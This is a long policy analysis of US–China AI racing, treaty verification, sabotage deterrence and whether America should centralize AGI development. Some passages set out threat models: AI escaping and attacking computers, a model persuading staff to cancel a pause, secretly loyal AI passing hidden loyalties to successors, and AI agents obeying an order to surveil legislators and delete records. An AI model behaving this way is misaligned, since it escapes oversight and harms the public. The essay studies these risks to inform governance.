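The same number determines how far the two sides have to trust each other. Let *q* be the chance that China holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*q* to America, and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result changes quickly as victory becomes more attractive:

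| Payoff for building alone | Confidence needed that the other side is holding back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 12 | No level is enough |

One example in *The Manhattan Trap* requires much more than 11% confidence that the rival is holding back. In it, America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. America therefore builds. To stop, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China was holding back. If the risks of war and tyranny raised the chance of disaster from building to 50%, it would need to be only 50% sure. *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't estimate the actual risks, so it shows only that the two countries could be in a trust dilemma.

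The tables also show how a national project could create its own rival. China may be holding back because it thinks America is. An American crash program would make China less confident of that, and once its confidence fell below the threshold, China would build too, even though it would still prefer that nobody did. American companies that openly pursue superintelligence may already have some of this effect, so the United States would have to restrain them as well for its promise to hold back to be credible.

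### What inspectors would have to find

Inspections let each side in a trust dilemma see that the other is holding back, though they don't change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns what else is there.

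The problem is smallest when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't mixed into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could reveal what satellites miss.

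This seems too optimistic. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but they can't show whether it is training a commercial model or a superintelligence, and private companies already build enormous ones. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are computing and notice if a country used its existing models to automate AI research, which could run on the same servers used to answer customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman admit that their plan gets harder if developers can spread training over many sites or need fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so a treaty based on counting data centers would mostly just delay it.

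Katzke and Futerman think such a treaty would need little enforcement, since in a trust dilemma nobody wants to cheat. The treaty would therefore depend on leaders' beliefs staying the same. If American scientists announced that they had solved the control problem, leaders would see more to gain from building AGI alone. The trust dilemma could then become a prisoner's dilemma, making a stable treaty unstable.

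### Breakout

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy. In arms control, breakout means moving quickly from what a treaty allows to a finished weapon. He draws a comparison with nuclear disarmament and cites a paper concluding that the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, made matters less stable.

He gives two motives for breaking out of a treaty, the reward for winning and the fear that others will break out. The reward is a motive only in a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear also applies in a trust dilemma, so he can show that a treaty could collapse without proving which dilemma applies.

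Whether a treaty would collapse depends largely on timing. It can survive cheating if the other side can detect the cheating and respond before the cheater finishes. If detection and response take six months, a cheater would fail under a treaty that stops both countries a year away from superintelligence, but win under one that stops them three months away. In Gan's main example, the second half of the progress from automated engineering to superintelligence takes only three months, so a limit near the end would be almost useless. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strong against a treaty that countries sign at the last moment, but weaker against one that stops them much earlier.

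The two sides need different things to be true:

| Premise | Case for racing | Case for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power | Must be true | Leaders need only fear it |
| The leader can finish before a rival attacks or catches up | Must be true | Not needed |
| The winner would keep control | Must be likely | Must be doubtful enough to make winning worse than restraint |
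| Others would detect cheating in time | Must be false, or a treaty would be safer | Must be likely, though not certain |

Racing requires more to go right than an agreement does, but an agreement requires both governments to doubt that victory is worth having, which is a demanding condition. Amodei has said that the evidence for this was not nearly strong enough in 2025. Katzke and Futerman's best point holds whether or not an agreement is feasible. Anyone who says that superintelligence would let America dominate China can't also assume that China would do nothing while America built it.

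### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. The three argue that no great power would let a rival make a serious bid for AI dominance, because the rival could disarm everyone else if it succeeded and endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first by spying and covert hacking, and if necessary by striking data centers.

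"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. An American Manhattan Project would be a large, visible target. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war by accident, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centers far from cities.

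Katzke and Futerman treat the same prediction as a reason to fear a race, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope it will prevent one. In the prisoner's dilemma, building alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint is worth 10. Suppose successful sabotage would leave the builder with 4. If the chance of success is above 25%, building alone is worth less than 10 on average, so restraint is the better choice as long as the other side holds back too. Unlike inspections, the threat of sabotage changes the payoffs, so it might deter a government that would otherwise want to win.

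Deterrence by sabotage has several weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence relies on missile launches that everyone can recognize, but nobody has agreed on when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, and a state that waits for proof may wait too long. Sabotage may also fail. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a developer with copies of its model elsewhere might lose only a few months. If the United States protected its systems against hacking, China would have to rely on missiles, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power over a computer program is hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

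A partly successful attack might be the worst outcome, because it could damage the safeguards on an advanced AI without destroying the AI, or convince the country attacked that it had to finish building the AI quickly. The threat of attack is a good reason not to announce a crash program, but it is not a reliable basis for lasting peace.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that officials in an AI race would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he considered the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme, and their own argument assumes only that a state wants to survive.

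### The "triple risk"

By October 2026, when Rendall and colleagues published their paper, critics of racing were making a broader argument, with somewhat more cautious claims about war. The three risks the paper describes are that America loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of AI. The paper synthesizes existing arguments without newly testing them. It isn't independent of the earlier critics, since it cites Katzke and Futerman several times and two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

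Its main addition is to describe how a race could lead to war without a deliberate attack on an AI project. Countries can't count AI ability the way they count one another's missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win a war. One of them might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. A country that feared a sudden strike might also let a computer decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. These dangers don't require superintelligence, so they are more plausible than a war to prevent it.

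Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would let America reach superintelligence first, and that America could then intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it with acceptable losses. He also assumes that the US government would use its victory to set up a safety regime, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

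They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, citing Lovely and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They add that America doesn't look fully committed either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. They fear that talk of a race will create one.

Rendall and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to share AI safety research with rivals, which needs no treaty. The aim is to prevent a rival's accident. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, for the same reason. Sharing the research is sensible, though better methods of control would also make superintelligence more attractive to build.

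### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments began to test some of these ideas in 2026. Trump visited China in May, and the two sides agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were coordinating the subject, and the talks would probably lean toward trade issues such as export controls. The trade negotiators' role gives the talks a regular channel, but it could also make AI safety something to bargain over.

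When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these together as the seventh of eight results. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term for AI. The Chinese list simply uses "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name of the talks doesn't mean that the governments were negotiating limits on AI far more capable than people.

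If an American AI escaped and began attacking Chinese computers, Washington could use an incident channel to tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement in mid-November about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, and that the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days before the meeting. According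 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

That promise would reduce the danger of automated nuclear launches if both countries kept it. It expands on one that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both promises are about how armies use AI, so a country could keep them and still race to superintelligence. Neither government has publicly offered to stop building it or to let the other inspect its data centers.

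The talks therefore suggest that the two governments can agree on some things about AI while they compete. They are weak evidence that either sees the race as a trust dilemma, because a government that fully intended to win would also want a hotline and human control of its weapons. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the dialogue will cover how to assess advanced models before their release. This topic, which Bessent described on November 10, is the most relevant to a treaty. If experts from both countries could agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them, their governments could define the point at which both should stop.

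## How a central project would be run, and who would control it

A treaty that set a stopping point would accomplish little unless the US government could make American developers stop there. A single government project would make this easier, because officials would have only one developer to stop. But the government could also gain that authority over separate private companies, and which approach it chose would affect who controlled the technology.

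### Control without ownership

A follow-up comment to *Soft Nationalization* points out that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. Suppose officials want to keep a company from training a particular model. They could buy the company, but they could also:

- require security clearances for its researchers, then withhold them
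- classify the research, as the government did with stealth aircraft
- take a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions
- refuse the company a permit to use that many advanced chips

Some of these steps might need new laws, but none would make the government responsible for running the company.

The Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, might allow the government to go much further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and also lets the president control the distribution of supplies needed for that work. If the government claimed nearly all of the best chips for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model, and the companies would lose their business even though their ownership had not changed. A literal reading of the act seems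 to permit this, but a president probably could not do it without approval from Congress or the courts.

*Soft Nationalization* illustrates the gradual approach with invented scenarios. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In response, the government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, and stations officials in the laboratories. In another, set in 2035, a biotech startup finds an AI technique that makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys the startup and bans private research on the technique, but doesn't take over the rest of the industry.

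Gradual control could give the government most of the power of a national project without anyone having designed the checks on it, a drawback the scenarios don't make clear. Taking over the whole industry would probably require a vote in Congress and a long public debate, while a clearance rule followed by a classified contract might attract little attention.

Public ownership wouldn't supply those checks either. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This argument doesn't depend on a race with China. Nationalization would give the public a claim to the benefits, but someone would still have to decide who may give the models orders.

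### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It considers how merging projects would affect racing, security and the distribution of power. Forethought calls it a rough note and is unsure of its conclusions.

A merger would end racing between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. But a merger should be compared with several companies under good regulation, which could also remove much of the pressure to rush. Competition also does some good by giving companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to seem responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

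Fewer projects could also mean fewer chances for an accident. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of an AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14%. A merger would reduce this to 5% only if the merged project were as careful as each company had been. With all three companies' chips, it might move faster and take larger risks.

A central project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might pool its own, perhaps more efficiently, and bureaucracy could slow a large project. Forethought also shares Futerman's worry that it would be politically difficult to pause a project created to beat China.

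A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could get the government's best protection, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more effort. If it grew large enough, it could also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and a strong motive to keep trying. This counts against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that security alone justifies a government project, especially since the government could require or provide strong security at several companies.

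Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have no American competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A president could work more closely with one project than with five. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. The government could order the project to share its models, but Forethought says this would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse.

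Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would be "net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It thinks the harm could outweigh the benefits even if the project had formal checks, since nobody has shown what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. But Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power if centralizing made AI somewhat safer.

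The argument assumes that the US government could regulate several companies well but couldn't restrain its own project. This is somewhat plausible, because governments are usually more willing to police others than themselves. Still, Forethought admits that good regulation is hard in such a new field, and that either arrangement depends on a competent government.

Forethought also doubts that rising costs will force the companies to merge. Suppose it costs a company $300 billion to develop AGI and the market is worth $700 billion. Two companies could split the market, earn $350 billion each and make a profit. If the market were worth only $500 billion, just one company could profit. The leader might instead pull ahead by using its AI to improve itself, but the government could require the company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also require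 it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

Some arrangements fall between a full merger and complete separation. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or separate companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval for each large increase in capability. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It later studied joint development by several governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but doesn't currently plan to continue that work.

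### Safety rules for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI. The paper assumes that it already has, with all development in one project under its direct control, and draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features:

- **Reporting:** technical staff promptly report dangerous abilities and can challenge decisions through a protected channel.
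- **Pauses:** both junior staff and the president can stop a training run.
- **A board:** outside experts approve or block the riskiest steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** one team checks that people follow the rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- **Crisis planning:** a separate office tracks China's progress and prepares for emergencies.
- **Verification:** a laboratory develops ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty.
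- **Limits on automated research:** the board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how far they may speed up the work.

The paper doesn't rank or score these features. Some could work alone, but others depend on each other, as the pause procedure shows:

1. A technician who sees signs of imminent danger tells a designated colleague, who stops the training run. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk people out of a pause.
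2. Within about an hour, the technician explains the decision to the audit and risk teams.
3. If the concern is credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours.
4. Training resumes only if the technical team convinces the board that it is safe, and the board should probably require more than a simple majority.

Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A spy inside the AGI project could misuse the procedure to delay the work, but couldn't keep training stopped for long without senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that risk because nobody can rule out that an AI could become dangerous within hours.

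The project would also need the board's permission before training a model, between the main stages of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access. Each time, the developers would present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. American regulators expect something similar from nuclear reactor designers, who have to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make such a case for AI much more advanced than today's, so following the rules would delay AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges.

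Pressure to weaken the rules is a serious problem for a project meant to win a race. Officials who believed that China was close behind would be tempted to weaken them, and the project's builders would have a reason to exaggerate the threat. Separating the crisis planning office from the builders would help with the exaggeration. The temptation for officials is harder to address, because China might in fact be close.

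The AGI board's authority would come from Congress. Its main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members to the nuclear board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board could block a training run. The Manhattan Project had no comparable board. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee in 1945, but they weren't full members and the government didn't have to follow their advice.

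Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside the paper's scope, but does include an attempt by insiders to seize power among the crises to plan for, and proposes responding with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. To keep the board itself from becoming too powerful, the paper limits it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic decisions to others. The board could stop a model that might escape, but would have much less say if a president wanted to use a perfectly obedient model against political opponents.

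### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the US government is likely to pursue a national project and that doing so would be too dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt. In their scenario, the government takes increasing control of American AI, tries to hold back other countries, and races to build superintelligence. They list seven ways this could fail, roughly in the order in which they might happen:

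1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get dangerous AI.
3. The project provokes sabotage or war.
4. Progress stalls, because there aren't enough chips or current methods stop working.
5. People lose control of the AI.
6. Superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage, for instance because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. The government fails to govern the technology properly.

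The project has to avoid all seven failures to reach its goals. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding them all would be 48%. In practice the failures are related, since hurrying makes the first less likely and the fifth more likely. They also differ in severity. If progress stalled, the government would have wasted a lot of money, but nobody would be in danger from superintelligence.

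The seventh includes two opposite problems. Someone could use the AI to take over the country if checks are weak, but with very strong checks, officials might worry so much about abuse that they never use the AI for the purpose that justified building it.

Barnett and Scher also rate the main risks of a national project and three alternatives:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
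|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries deter each other through sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, a national project is better than light regulation at keeping AI away from malicious users, worse on war and lasting tyranny, and no better on loss of control. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they already favored a halt, so the ratings are useful mainly for showing where they expect trade-offs. Their high rating for the risk of a lasting bad regime is also somewhat at odds with their doubts about Forethought's argument. They say it is unclear whether having several companies would spread power more evenly, because AI could still produce enormous inequality and one company could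 use it for extortion.

Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in a merger. If the government later decided that AI was too dangerous, it would have fewer developers to stop, and the project's staff could start working on ways to enforce a halt. They also suggest that a national project would be safer if it aimed for one particular strategic capability instead of general superintelligence. But a halt would require someone in the government to recognize the danger and then give up the power that the project was about to provide.

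### Seizing power at home

A leader who wants to seize power illegally usually needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. AI could make such refusals much less effective by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three ways in which AI could help a small group take over:

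- **Open loyalty:** AI replaces soldiers and officials, and obeys whoever is at the top.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone trains an AI to serve a hidden master, and it passes that loyalty on to the systems it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

A central project would make exclusive access much more likely, since nobody else in the country would have comparable AI. Secret loyalties might also be harder to find, because fewer independent experts could look for them. Open loyalty depends more on how the armed forces use AI, so it could be a danger even if several companies supplied the AI.

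In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues for relying on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders. He calls this argument "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, who trusted long-lasting institutions more than new designs. He adds that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by letting private companies have their own.

This is a good argument against giving one chief executive sole control of superintelligence, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A president with thousands of warheads still needs people's cooperation to arrest protesters, read everyone's mail or run a ministry, all of which an automated workforce could do.

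*America's Superintelligence Project* considers the race already under way, but it warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and that a national project would need robust oversight. Aschenbrenner also asks how the checks and balances would work, and says hardly anyone has tried to figure this out. Long-established institutions could also supervise several private companies, so their record isn't by itself a reason to merge them into one project.

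### An order with no one left to refuse it

Suppose a congressional committee is about to vote on limits on the project. The project's director tells its AI agents to search the members' private messages for anything embarrassing and then delete all records of the search.

If people did the work, the order might pass through 40 analysts, lawyers and system administrators. If each had an independent 5% chance of refusing and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87%. If automation left only three people, the chance would fall to 14%. If the director could give the order directly to the AI agents, the chance would be zero unless the agents refused. People in an office influence each other, so the first figure is probably too high, but the chance would still fall as the staff shrank.

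Adding more agents doesn't restore the protection that 40 people with separate consciences provided. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million agents doing research, but if they are copies of one model with the same instructions, they will mostly respond to the order in the same way, because whether they refuse depends on a single training process.

The safety features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would catch some versions of this order. The rules on reporting dangerous abilities probably wouldn't apply, because searching messages is a fairly ordinary ability, and the channel for dissent would help only if a person objected. The board would get a vote if the agents needed access to new systems, but perhaps not if they already had that access for counterintelligence. An auditor could discover the search afterward if the agents' activity were recorded somewhere the director couldn't alter. A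 court could then rule the search illegal, but it would need people, or AI systems outside the director's control, to enforce the ruling.

Aschenbrenner's suggestion of training AI to follow the Constitution would help most here, as long as the director couldn't retrain the model. Someone the director doesn't supervise could be required to approve any change to its training, and outside experts could test the model for hidden loyalties. The agents would also have to recognize the order as illegal, which a careful director might make harder by claiming that the committee had a Chinese spy on its staff instead of asking openly for blackmail material.

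If several companies remained, a president who wanted an obedient AI could still approach each one and hire the most willing. A larger number might even make a willing company easier to find. But a private company can refuse in public and take the government to court, as Anthropic did during its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, which the Cairo Review credits with bringing the question of nationalization to wider attention. An official running a laboratory inside a government project could also object, but the president could replace that official and give the order again.

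## What the United States government did in 2025 and 2026, against the forecast

By December 2026 the United States still had no government project to build AGI. The White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were much more involved with AI companies than they had been in 2024, which roughly matches Aschenbrenner's broad prediction. The table shows how his narrower predictions have turned out so far. Several have deadlines in 2028 or later, so "not yet due" means only that they could still come true.

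| Prediction | Deadline | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington is alarmed, and officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project | 2026/27 | Partly met | Congress's China commission asked for one in 2024. In 2026 officials discussed taking stakes in AI companies, but the administration has not publicly proposed a crash program. |
| The laboratories lock down their secrets | Mid-2026 | Not met | Companies still run their own security. *America's Superintelligence Project* described their research in 2025 as open to espionage and sabotage. |
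| The leading laboratories merge | 2027/28 | Not yet due | Dubach found no merger by May 2026, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. |
| Congress appropriates trillions | 2027/28 | Not yet due | It had not by May 2026, and private investors were paying for the largest data centers. |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | 2027/28 | Not yet due | They still work for competing companies. |
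| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | End of the decade | Not yet due | None existed by May 2026, and Washington was using AI policy as leverage in trade talks with its allies. |

The deadline for locking down the laboratories comes from Aschenbrenner's warning in June 2024 that, without much better security, important breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner was right that the knowledge would spread but wrong about how, because Chinese companies kept up by reading papers and working out American methods themselves. This is hard to confirm because successful thefts rarely become public. But tighter laboratory security would not have stopped the copying that Dubach describes.

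The coalition now looks like the least likely of the predictions, because the government moved away from it for much of 2025. Aschenbrenner expected officials who took AGI seriously to tighten chip controls. The Trump administration instead scrapped a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the government got 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming denial. The department tightened some restrictions again in November 2026, so the policy could still change direction.

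Aschenbrenner also asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" and expected the answer to be no. In November 2025 the administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. He had once said the UAE might give up its own superintelligence project in return for peaceful benefits, but the chip sales were ordinary commercial sales.

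Congress may never have to appropriate trillions, because companies have already raised so much. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private venture, as a $500 billion plan over four years. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would now be about $100 billion a year, roughly what Stargate's investors have committed. The article calls Stargate a step toward a new Manhattan Project, which is true of its size, but the government does not pay for it or decide what it builds.

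Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts did much better. Dubach credits him with expecting models that reason at length, four months before OpenAI released one. His fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*.

Dubach explains the difference by saying that computing power and electricity demand follow fairly steady trends, while political coalitions depend on elections and on who holds office. That is reasonable, but it does not fully excuse Aschenbrenner's forecast. He treated the project as inevitable, so it should have survived a change of president, and Patel had told him in 2024 that Trump would probably win.

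### Steps that resemble a project

Of the government's actions, the Genesis Mission best fits the name "Manhattan Project." Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the original. The order requires the Energy Department, whose national laboratories descend partly from the Manhattan Project, to connect their supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in a single platform where AI agents can test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

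Genesis is a national project in that the government sets the goal and the timetable, but the goal is to use AI to speed up work on problems such as fusion and new materials, not to build AGI. For now it resembles the Apollo program more than the Manhattan Project. The companies contribute models and computing while remaining competitors, and the order provides no new money. Genesis could become more than this, since a platform that automates science could also automate some AI research.

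Congress took a smaller step the next month. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems that approach or achieve AGI. The committee is supposed to forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries are doing, and propose how the armed forces should adopt such systems and limit their risks. Its report is due at the end of January 2027. The committee matters because it makes Pentagon officials responsible for answering questions that Aschenbrenner predicted they would be asking at about this time. But it plans for AGI built by others and has no authority to build its own.

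Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026. The *Washington Examiner*, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), describes it as an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the name does not show that he plans a project like Aschenbrenner's. The choice of leader is more informative, because the intelligence director coordinates agencies that collect and analyze secrets. Clayton is well placed to find out what China and the companies are doing, but not to run a laboratory. On Cheng's scale of government control, a task force of this kind would mostly add visibility.

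The request about cryptography came closest to the secrecy of the 1940s. In early December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that they had found weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

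Here a security agency was trying to decide which AI research should happen and who should know the results. That is much closer to Aschenbrenner's project than a supercomputer for fusion research. It also recalls Szilard, who persuaded Fermi to withhold his graphite measurements before the government had much of a program. But the agency asked companies to hold back, offered no program of its own, and relied on their goodwill.

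Whether goodwill is enough depends on who else can make the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that the findings will stay in one country or a few companies. In the late 1970s, the agency tried to restrict academic work on codes. This led to a system in which researchers could submit papers for voluntary review, but strong cryptography spread around the world anyway. With AI, the agency only has to persuade a handful of companies, at least until other models catch up.

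### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a finished product, the AI model Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and according to Dubach, Claude was the first AI model the government allowed on classified networks. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

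In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" if it didn't drop its limits on Claude. The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and it would keep other contractors from using Claude in their military work. The Pentagon's other threat was to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide the model without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

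Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, which rested on a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

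The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same argument could apply to any AI company. When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, it limits how the government can use that model. Aschenbrenner compared his project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, but Boeing has no similar control over which targets its bombers attack. A government that won't accept such limits from one supplier has a reason to want control over how all of them train their models, whoever owns the companies.

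So far, though, the dispute counts against a merger. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. If there had been only one American laboratory, the government would have had to accept its terms or take it over. Competition let the government avoid that choice, and it let Anthropic refuse without depriving the armed forces of advanced AI. But competition also made the refusal much less effective, which people who fear an obedient military AI will see as a drawback.

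Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that the two sides are closer than the lawsuits suggest. A four-member trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and one member heads a prominent national security think tank. On this view, the security establishment gained influence without having to buy the company. One trustee in four gives some influence, but not enough to get the Pentagon the contract it wanted.

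### The new case for public ownership

Talk of nationalization revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate release. Some people admired the company's restraint, while others asked why a company should have such a model at all.

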